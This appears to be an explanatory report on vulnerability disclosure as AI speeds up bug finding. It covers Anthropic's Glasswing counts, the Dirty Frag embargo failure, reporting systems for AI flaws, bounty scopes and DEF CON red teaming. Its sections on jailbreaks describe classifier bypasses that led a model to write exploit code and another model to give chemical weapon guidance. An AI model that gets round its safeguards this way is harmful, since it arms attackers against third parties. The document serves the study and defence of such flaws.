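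That delay probably explains part of the gap, but there was a similar gap in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared 421 patches on the dashboard with 202 in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary does not reconcile the two counts. The dashboard's 629 is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have patched, because it is meant to include every reported flaw that now has a fix. But it is Anthropic's own count, and outsiders can't use the ledger to verify the other 412.

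Garrity counted 442 CVE numbers. Some flaws get a number before they are patched, and some patched flaws never get one. He also searches sources outside the ledger, such as changes to the Linux kernel that credit Anthropic.

VulnCheck's most serious mistake concerns duplicates. The ledger listed two in September and 1,670 in November, and Garrity took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" to mean that two of Anthropic's own findings were the same bug. The company removed these from its totals in November. This only weakly defends Anthropic, because it had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers who were complaining about duplicate reports.

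Anthropic's most flattering figure is that the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but this includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that a maintainer would never bother to fix. Garrity reported that curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic sends findings to projects that ask for them. The developers confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and had nine left to assess. No outside firm checks OSS Scanner's reports, so curl's results don't disprove the 94.2%, but they do show how much sorting maintainers have to do when nobody checks the reports first.

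Maintainers also gave the flaws lower severity ratings than Claude did. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. He also found evidence of attacks for only two of the 442 CVEs. He thinks this undermines Anthropic's warnings, but it is weak evidence either way, because the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

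VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities deserve attention, so it benefits if people believe that most AI findings don't. Anthropic sells the models and a code-scanning product, so it benefits from large counts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), written before most of the ledger existed, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The hashes partly address that objection, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether a hidden finding is a serious flaw or a mistake.

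### Two researchers, nine hours apart

A backlog matters more if other people can find the same flaws. In April, a researcher at the security company Theori used the company's AI tools to help find a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw, which Theori named Copy Fail, let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. When Copy Fail became public at the end of the month, the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes did not go far enough.

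Kim reported one related flaw to the kernel's security team on 29 April and another on 30 April. Nine hours after the second report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw, according to a timeline by the security company Reconix. People now call the two flaws Dirty Frag.

Chen's rediscovery did no damage. He reported the flaw privately, and on 4 May he proposed the approach that the developers eventually used to fix it. The embargo failed for another reason. Linux network developers usually post a fix in public straight away but don't say why it matters, hoping that nobody will notice it among thousands of other changes. On 7 May Kim gave the details to a private mailing list for Linux distributors. Publication was set for 12 May, but a working attack appeared online on the day Kim shared the details.

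A programmer who goes by SiCk had published at least one of the attacks in circulation. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) denied any contact with the people under the embargo. Another researcher had publicly remarked that one of the new fixes looked related to Copy Fail, and SiCk had worked out the attack from that fix. SiCk apologised to Kim, who published his own account that day after consulting Linux maintainers. The Record reported that no patch was available to users yet, and the distributors rushed to produce one. Kaminsky's embargo had collapsed in a similar way in 2008, when an outsider made a good guess about a flaw that was already publicly known to exist.

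AI makes it easier to spot a quiet fix. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) reports a small test on three chatbots. All three recognised the fix that SiCk had used as a security patch. When given only the changed lines of code, one answered that it was definitely a security patch, one that it probably was, and one that it was unlikely to be. The test ran each model once and included no ordinary changes for comparison, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms an attacker would have to check. But a program that reads every change to Linux no longer needs to be very accurate to be worth running.

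### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that the chance of somebody else finding a flaw is the same every day, and that rediscovery takes *m* days on average. The chance of getting through one day without a rediscovery is then 1 − 1/*m*. The chance of getting through *T* days is (1 − 1/*m*) multiplied by itself *T* times, which is very close to

exp(−*T*/*m*).

The table gives the chance that a flaw stays secret for the whole embargo. The values of *m* are illustrative, not measurements.

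| Length of embargo | *m* = 1,000 days | *m* = 60 days | *m* = 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 99% | 89% | 25% |
| 30 days | 97% | 61% | under 1% |
| 45 days | 96% | 47% | under 1% |
| 90 days | 91% | 22% | under 1% |

With *m* at 1,000 days, a 90-day embargo holds 91% of the time. If *m* falls to 60 days, it holds only 22% of the time. Cutting the embargo to 30 days raises that to 61%. To get back to 91%, the embargo would have to be cut to between five and six days.

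No single value of *m* is right for all flaws, because other people find the easy ones almost at once and the hard ones may stay secret for years. Kim and Chen were both looking at code that Copy Fail had just made famous, so their nine hours are weak evidence of how soon someone else would find an obscure flaw in a program that nobody is scanning.

Still, several findings suggest that *m* is shorter than before. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that several researchers regularly report the same AI-found bug to the team at about the same time, often on the same day. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate.

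The formula also treats every rediscovery as equally bad. If a second researcher reports the flaw privately, as Chen did, the maintainer has one more email to answer and perhaps a better patch. If a criminal finds it, users are in danger and nobody tells the maintainer. Maintainers can count only the rediscoveries that people report, so it is hard to know how often criminals find the same flaws.

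### Shorter deadlines, or none

On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 onwards. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days for both. If a maintainer doesn't reply, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, down from 45. It will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws in technical standards that many products share.

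Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm assumed that people would write patches at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and that AI has changed both. The table supports the second point. But a shorter deadline makes users safer only if it produces patches sooner, or if users can protect themselves without a patch. With *m* at 60 days, there is a 39% chance that someone else finds a flaw within 30 days. If the maintainer has no patch by then and Anthropic publishes the details, the chance that attackers can learn about the flaw rises to 100%.

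Companies with engineers to spare may well respond to the deadline, but it's less clear how it helps a volunteer who already has more reports than they have time to handle. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well within the 30 days. But that average can only include patched flaws, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others object to reports that come without fixes. In a mailing-list discussion in April, the developer Lucas Holt said that anyone who publishes a flaw found by AI should at least use the AI to write a possible patch. Stenberg says that the reports curl gets are easy to generate and rarely contain fixes. Anthropic has promised to include a patch or temporary workaround where it can, and to agree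 on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. If Anthropic keeps those promises, they may help maintainers more than the new deadlines do.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic will enforce its deadlines. In the same announcement, it disclosed that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws that were already past the 90-day limit. It gave their maintainers another 30 days. This is understandable, since publishing many unpatched flaws in widely used software could do a lot of harm. But Project Zero rarely made exceptions, and maintainers who have seen Anthropic let the 90-day limit pass have less reason to expect it to enforce the 30-day extension.

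Others doubt that an embargo is worth having at all. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started the April discussion by asking whether to assume that others could easily find any flaw that AI had found. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) explained that his colleagues were breaking embargoes by mistake because they had too many to manage, and that developers were pasting secret reports into public chatbots to get help with the fixes. He said many more people could help if he made reports public at once.

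Stanley's colleagues gave him reasons to keep the embargoes. Some AI companies promise not to train models on what business customers type. When companies do train on it, the information takes around six months to reach a new model, and a 90-day embargo is over by then. Scanning also still takes time and money, so the claim that anyone could find the flaw with AI may just mean that anyone could find it with enough effort. Stanley was not entirely convinced, but decided for the time being only to remind people to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with chatbots.

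The kernel developers went further in the rules that Torvalds announced in May. Anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must now treat it as public, but should keep the code that triggers it private unless a maintainer asks for it. Other researchers can then see that someone has already reported the bug, but the public doesn't get a tested attack. If a flaw is still secret, the team will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, noted that the maintainers of several programs that run the internet's domain name system seemed to be reaching similar conclusions.

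Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team at Google, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that people who report vulnerabilities now have little to offer maintainers. Maintainers had treated these reports as an obligation, though they could ignore any other message. They gave the finder a quick reply and public credit, and in return the finder gave them a rare insight and kept it secret long enough for them to act on it. Now maintainers can run the same AI models as the finder, and so can attackers. Maintainers lack the time to work out which findings are real, and a stranger's report is about as likely to be useful as the model's own output.

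This is a good argument against an automatic duty to answer every report. Its weak point is the comparison with attackers. Valsorda thinks they probably have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones, but an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, while a maintainer who wants to protect users has to deal with all of them. He conceded in a footnote that not quite everyone could run the best models yet, though he expected openly available ones to catch up within one to three months.

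Stenberg put something close to Valsorda's conclusion into practice in the summer, when curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Valsorda at first argued that this went too far, but by the time he wrote his essay, he could no longer think of a reason why answering reports was the best use of the time maintainers spend protecting users.

### A central place for reports

Companies and governments have mostly responded by setting up organisations to receive the reports. Poireault counted at least five industry projects announced within two months. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell in May, mainly for Red Hat's business customers. Chainguard, a software security company, announced Athena in mid-June. Quincy Castro, its head of security, told Poireault that banks had approached the company after AI models found flaws that the banks were not equipped to fix. The other three were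 an alliance of financial firms, a group that NVIDIA introduced in July, and Akrites.

Akrites comes closest to being a common centre. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced it on 25 June with 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. The members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and several banks and telecoms companies. They contribute money and engineers to a shared team, which follows a single disclosure process. If an important program has no active maintainer, the team will maintain it as a last resort.

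Francis Perron, who directs the team, wrote in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that by default Akrites will check that a flaw is real, combine duplicate reports and prepare a patch before it discloses anything. Maintainers say they have no time for these jobs. Akrites therefore tackles both a coordination problem and a public-good problem. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security, which The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported in August, only partly address the second. Credits can pay for a model to look through reports or draft patches, but they don't give maintainers an income.

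The US government has its own plan, Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July. It is meant to produce a clearinghouse, a central office that takes in reports and coordinates the patches. The clearinghouse would cover open-source software and American companies that run critical infrastructure. Poireault lists CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies among the likely participants. A government can offer steadier funding than volunteers can, though the CVE programme's contract scare shows that this isn't guaranteed. Researchers in other countries may hesitate to send unpatched flaws to an office that involves a foreign military.

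So many new centres could recreate the problem they are supposed to solve, because a finder now has to choose among them or send the same report to several. One subscriber to the mailing list where Perron was writing worried that Akrites would compete with the existing private list for Linux distributors. Coopersmith replied that the distributors' list comes in only after a project has fixed a flaw, so the two work at different stages. Perron confirmed this and added that Akrites intends to use existing procedures. That answers the subscriber's worry, but it is still unclear how Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle will divide the work.

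If Akrites works as planned, it will act as a centre between finders and maintainers, and maintainers will again receive a manageable number of reports worth reading, which the 90-day norm no longer provided. Under that norm, any researcher could set a date and publish without asking anyone. A researcher who goes through Akrites hands much of the work, and probably some control over timing, to a team that Akrites's members pay for. Nobody has to use it, and the kernel's developers are moving in the opposite direction by making AI-found bugs public from the start. Both approaches may survive, with public handling for flaws that anyone can find and a private centre for those harder to find or fix.

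The private route revives the dispute over who gets early warning, which caused much anger after Meltdown and Spectre. Akrites promises to keep flaws confidential and to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can exploit them, so some operators will be able to prepare before everyone else who runs the same software. Eighteen of the 19 founding members are companies, and the launch announcement does not explain how Akrites will decide which operators to help first.

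## Reporting flaws in AI models

When curl's developers fix a bug, they can point to the lines of code that changed, and anyone can try the old attack on the new version. A company that changes how its chatbot behaves can seldom prove the fix as clearly. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process. Two years later, companies still disagree about which flaws they want to hear about.

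### What counts as a flaw, and as a fix

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone until 1 July. At first, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

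Whether Amazon had found a flaw is debatable. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight of the other models it tested could write the same demonstration, so an attacker gained nothing new. Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review the government's report. She told *The Atlantic* that this was just "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the jailbreak got inside that margin, so it broke Anthropic's policy. At a company with a looser policy, the same behavior might not have been a flaw.

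Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose that exactly 1% of attempts still got through and that each attempt was independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This overstates the danger, because Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Still, few people would call a software flaw fixed if the attack worked once in every 100 tries. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic could stop more attacks by making it stricter, but that would annoy more programmers, so it has to decide how many successful attacks and how many blocked harmless requests it will accept.

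Severity is just as hard to define. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program. In December 2021, when no other tool could discover the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero on the first measure because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A rival's new release can therefore make a jailbreak less severe even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed.

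One flaw can also affect many companies. If their products all run on the same model, its developer may be able to fix the flaw for everyone. But models that different companies trained separately can share a weakness too, and then each company needs its own fix. Someone has to tell them all, but the person who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking the others, according to Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC.

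### Twelve reporting systems

Before they designed FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 places to report AI flaws. OpenAI ran two, and Anthropic and Google ran one each. The rest were public databases, coordination bodies such as CERT/CC, and Mozilla's AI bounty platform, 0DIN. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to publication, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

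The reporting forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. A short form attracts more reports, but engineers may not be able to reproduce the flaw from what it collects. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave these details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they rely on this information to decide which reports are urgent.

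Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. The lack of guidance elsewhere is a serious gap for image generators, because possessing the evidence or sending it to the developer may be a crime.

Longpre and colleagues then showed early versions of their own form to the 49 experts they consulted. The security researchers among them tried the form on flaws they had found. They wanted fewer questions, while the companies and databases that would receive the reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it hides questions that don't apply.

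### One report through FLARE-AI

The FLARE-AI paper includes a sample report about an attack on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's programming interface let users see and adjust the scores a model gave to possible next words. Researchers combined the answers to many queries to work out numbers OpenAI had kept secret in the final layer of two models, ada and babbage.

The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the report stops there and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which of four types the report falls under: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. In the sample report, both answers are yes, so it is classified as a security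 incident.

That first yes in the designers' own example is questionable, because the researchers extracted the numbers as a test. Another reporter might reasonably have said that no harm had occurred, and the form would then have shown different questions.

The reporter then names the affected system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. In the sample, the reporter rates the flaw's severity as high and its prevalence as uncommon, and plans to publish within 30 days. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It doesn't keep a copy by default, and the reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone. If the reporter wants to send it, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers and the reporter chooses among them.

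A report sent to CERT/CC goes into VINCE, the system it uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number. This coordination could reach every company with the same weakness, but skilled people have to read each report. FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send without adding people to read them, so it could overwhelm reviewers, as this year's flood of AI-found bugs overwhelmed software maintainers.

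The paper describes FLARE-AI sending one report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but the system has not yet been tested on that scale. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration on 1 July that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). For the others, it produced a file and a list of places to send it. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster triage.

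### Which flaws companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) report the widest survey of companies' disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists, which covered model developers, AI applications and tools for building them. They looked for each company's policy on bounty platforms, on company websites and through search engines.

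Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no discoverable way to report a vulnerability. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Most companies with a channel did not mention AI flaws in their policies, though that doesn't always mean they reject such reports. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, had no policy on AI flaws but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through the tool's AI agent.

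Piao and colleagues counted how many of the policies that mentioned AI accepted reports of each type of flaw. The types included model extraction (copying a model's secret internals, as in the FLARE-AI sample), prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
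|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own trade secrets, and are much less willing to accept reports about what a model tells its users. Piao and colleagues compared what companies accept with 320 incidents involving the same companies in the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The true mismatch is probably smaller, because the database relies heavily on news stories, which cover embarrassing chatbot answers more often than quietly repaired security holes.

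### What has changed since the 2025 proposal

In early 2025, people who found a flaw in an AI model either emailed the developer and heard no more about it or shamed the company on social media, Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published that year by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a remedy.

Longpre and Appel summarised the proposal's four parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Finders would use a standard report, with figures on how often the bad output appears. Developers would run disclosure programmes that covered safety as well as security, and offer safe harbor to researchers who followed the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, set an embargo and eventually make the flaw public.

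The standard report now exists as FLARE-AI, and CERT/CC can do some of the proposed centre's work. Companies have moved more slowly. In March 2026 OpenAI started a bounty for safety flaws, mainly in products that act on a user's behalf, such as its web browser. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 for serious problems if the finder can reproduce them consistently and suggest a fix. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine easily finds.

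OpenAI handles the more dangerous jailbreaks in private. This year it turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It pays the full amount for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic has a similar private programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to the non-disclosure agreements that both programmes require. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. It is unclear whether a researcher who signs may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. These agreements also prevent researchers from threatening to publish if a company ignores their report, and that threat is what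 makes the 90-day software deadline work.

The case for secrecy is stronger for flaws in AI models than in ordinary software. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon can be dangerous as soon as someone posts it, and users of a hosted chatbot have no patch to install, so they gain less from the details. This justifies keeping the prompt and the answers secret, but it doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, with exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other affected labs.

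Anthropic came close to this with the channel it opened for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 dispute. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it opened the channel because of government pressure, since its programme for reporting weapons jailbreaks remains closed even though the risk from those is no smaller. They are probably right that pressure mattered, but weapons instructions are also harder to discuss safely in public.

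Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety team instead. Barton-Cooper emailed the team in October 2025, with screenshots and redacted evidence that SpaceXAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Are the exclusions justified?

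OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour do not suit a bounty because the company cannot fix them individually. Google similarly says that jailbreaks need long-term work by people from several fields. In the Fable 5 case, however, Anthropic built and deployed a classifier against one technique in less than three weeks, although it was under exceptional pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But Anthropic itself thinks that probably no model can ever be completely immune. Companies can therefore often stop a particular jailbreak, although they can't promise that a similar one won't work soon afterwards. This uncertainty justifies paying less for each report, but it is a poor reason to refuse to read them.

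Google also told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This makes sense if the worst result is an insult the user asked for. Ordinary security research treats the user as the person to protect, but when a user asks for help with a weapon, the user is the attacker and the victims are elsewhere, so the number of affected sessions is a poor measure of the harm.

Meta excludes problems that a finder cannot reproduce consistently. Engineers need some way to test a fix, but a model's output is often partly random, and attackers can try again. If a jailbreak works one time in 20 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To account for this, reports under the 2025 proposal would include a success rate, which would also let the company measure whether its fix helped.

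The work of sorting reports is a more convincing reason for a narrow scope. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it tested. A company that paid $50,000 for each would spend a large sum on variations of the same idea. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues of the same problem. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning, because small changes of wording make duplicates hard to spot. A company could also accept every serious report but pay only for new methods.

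Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies have another, unstated motive. A written report shows that a developer knew about a danger, so a victim's lawyers could later use it as evidence of negligence. This would explain some of the silence, but so would an overworked safety team, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is. Both authors have a stake in the argument, since FAR.AI tests models for several labs and Barton-Cooper wrote the report that SpaceXAI never properly answered.

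### Legal protection in late 2026

Whether a company accepts reports of a kind of flaw also affects the finder's legal position. Trying to make a chatbot produce dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use, and a company's safe harbor may not protect a researcher who does this if the company has excluded jailbreaks from its programme. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of those that didn't, but these clauses cover only research that the policy's rules allow.

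Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. HackerOne (January 2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research so that companies would not have to write their own. It complements an older safe harbor for security research that many companies use. The new one is only a promise by the companies that adopt it, and a researcher who tests several companies' models needs a promise from each company.

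The law gives little protection to people who look for flaws in AI models. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and how the policy applies to someone testing whether a model shows bias or gives advice on weapons is less clear.

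US copyright law also restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years. In 2024 it refused one for AI security research. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the research-protection project disclose.io, advocates could try again in a new round, for which petitions are due by 24 August 2026. In Britain, a draft defence for security researchers would have covered about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals. It would have applied only to British nationals with a particular professional charter, and only to scanning.

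Europe has focused more on the companies. A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, calls for organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear disclosure policy. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* says the standard is not itself binding but is likely to influence regulators, auditors and buyers. A published policy would help researchers know where to report flaws, though it could still exclude jailbreaks.

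### Four registries without a network

Several organisations keep records of AI failures so that people can learn from them regardless of what the company decides. The table compares four of these, based on Longpre and colleagues' survey.

| Registry | What it mainly collects | Fields (required) | Route to publication | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms that the news media have reported | 19 (7) | Yes | No |
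| AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database | Weaknesses in security, ethics or performance | 13–19 (6) | Yes | No |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards, for comparison across countries | 29 (7) | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Deliberate attacks on AI systems | 53 (15) | No | Yes |

The OECD row describes a common reporting framework that some governments, including the Netherlands, use to share information internally. The OECD had not turned this framework into a public form by the time of the survey, though it does run a monitor that tracks incidents and hazards.

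These registries do not all count the same thing. If a chatbot gives several people dangerous medical advice, the AI Incident Database might record the harm to each person as a separate incident, while AVID might record a single weakness in the model. MITRE would be interested mainly if an attack on the chatbot had caused the advice. Combining the totals requires deciding which records describe the same problem, and no shared number links them as CVE numbers link software warnings. Longpre and colleagues cite only two CVE entries for machine learning, presumably leaving out ordinary bugs in AI software.

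The registries also serve different users. The AI Incident Database had collected 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024, and anyone can study them. A company that tells MITRE how an attacker got into its systems may not want that report made public. Merging the two registries would mean either hiding records that are now open or discouraging companies from reporting attacks.

Reporting systems use different formats. With 12 systems, converting every format directly into every other would take 12 × 11 = 132 converters. If each system instead converted to and from a common format, 24 would be enough. This is the main attraction of FLARE-AI, which lets each system keep its own form. The systems would still have to agree on the common format, and somebody would have to pay to keep the converters working. A converter can't supply information that the original form had no field for.

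New schemes keep appearing. In August 2026, a group that includes NVIDIA and Microsoft proposed another, according to Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*. If the new scheme has its own report format, FLARE-AI will need two more converters and someone to maintain them.

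## Public red teaming: DEF CON and the Gray Swan Arena

A reporting form is useful only after somebody has found a flaw. To find flaws, organisers have since 2023 also invited strangers to attack AI models at a set time and under agreed rules. At an open event, such as those at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, participants can look for many kinds of failure, and human judges assess their findings. In a prize arena, a company lists the exact failures it wants found, software does most of the judging, and the best attackers win money.

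### Las Vegas, 2023

The first big open event took place in August 2023. Two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organised it with AI Village, a group that runs part of DEF CON. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, including 220 students SeedAI flew in. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, report 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person.

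Contestants picked tasks from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. KQED reported that getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group earned 50. The organisers accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. Contestants did best at getting models to produce faulty maths, where 76% of submissions succeeded, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The rate was 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information, and contestants found it harder to trick the models into breaking their own rules.

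The 2,244 participants showed that chatbots made mistakes in arithmetic, which companies already knew. A more useful finding was that the most successful methods for getting bad answers were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so a user could get the same answers by accident.

The organisers planned to hold back the report and data for about six months, until February 2024, so that companies had time to fix what the contestants had found (Radanliev, 2023, *Red Teaming Generative AI/NLP, the BB84 quantum cryptography protocol*). The published report and data did not identify which company's model had produced which answer. A ranking would have been unfair anyway, because some companies had entered research models with little safety training, while others had entered products with extra layers of protection. But without names, outsiders couldn't check whether a company had fixed anything.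 The report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), mentions no fixes. Staff of Google and Cohere helped write the report, and the companies saw it before publication.

The 2023 DEF CON event had aims beyond getting models fixed. According to Crouse's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023), the organisers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public awareness of how AI systems fail as a separate purpose of such events. The 2023 event probably served that purpose well, even if no company changed its model as a result.

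### Attacking the documentation in 2024

AI Village set a harder task the following August. Participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. They had to show that the system's behaviour contradicted its model card, not just get a single bad answer as before. A model card is a public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

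For example, according to the card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* uses this claim to explain the rules. Suppose the model refuses exactly 95% of such questions. The chance of at least one harmful answer to 20 of them is then

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

so one harmful answer is no evidence against the card. Four or more harmful answers would occur less than 2% of the time, which is much better evidence, provided that the 20 questions are a fair sample. That condition is hard to meet in a contest because hackers naturally choose questions they expect to work.

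*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people submitted 200 reports over two days. Staff of the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing non-profit, sat in a corner of the room and judged whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card. They compared the work to 200 small peer reviews. To save time, they did the easy checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the participant had found another example of a known type of failure.

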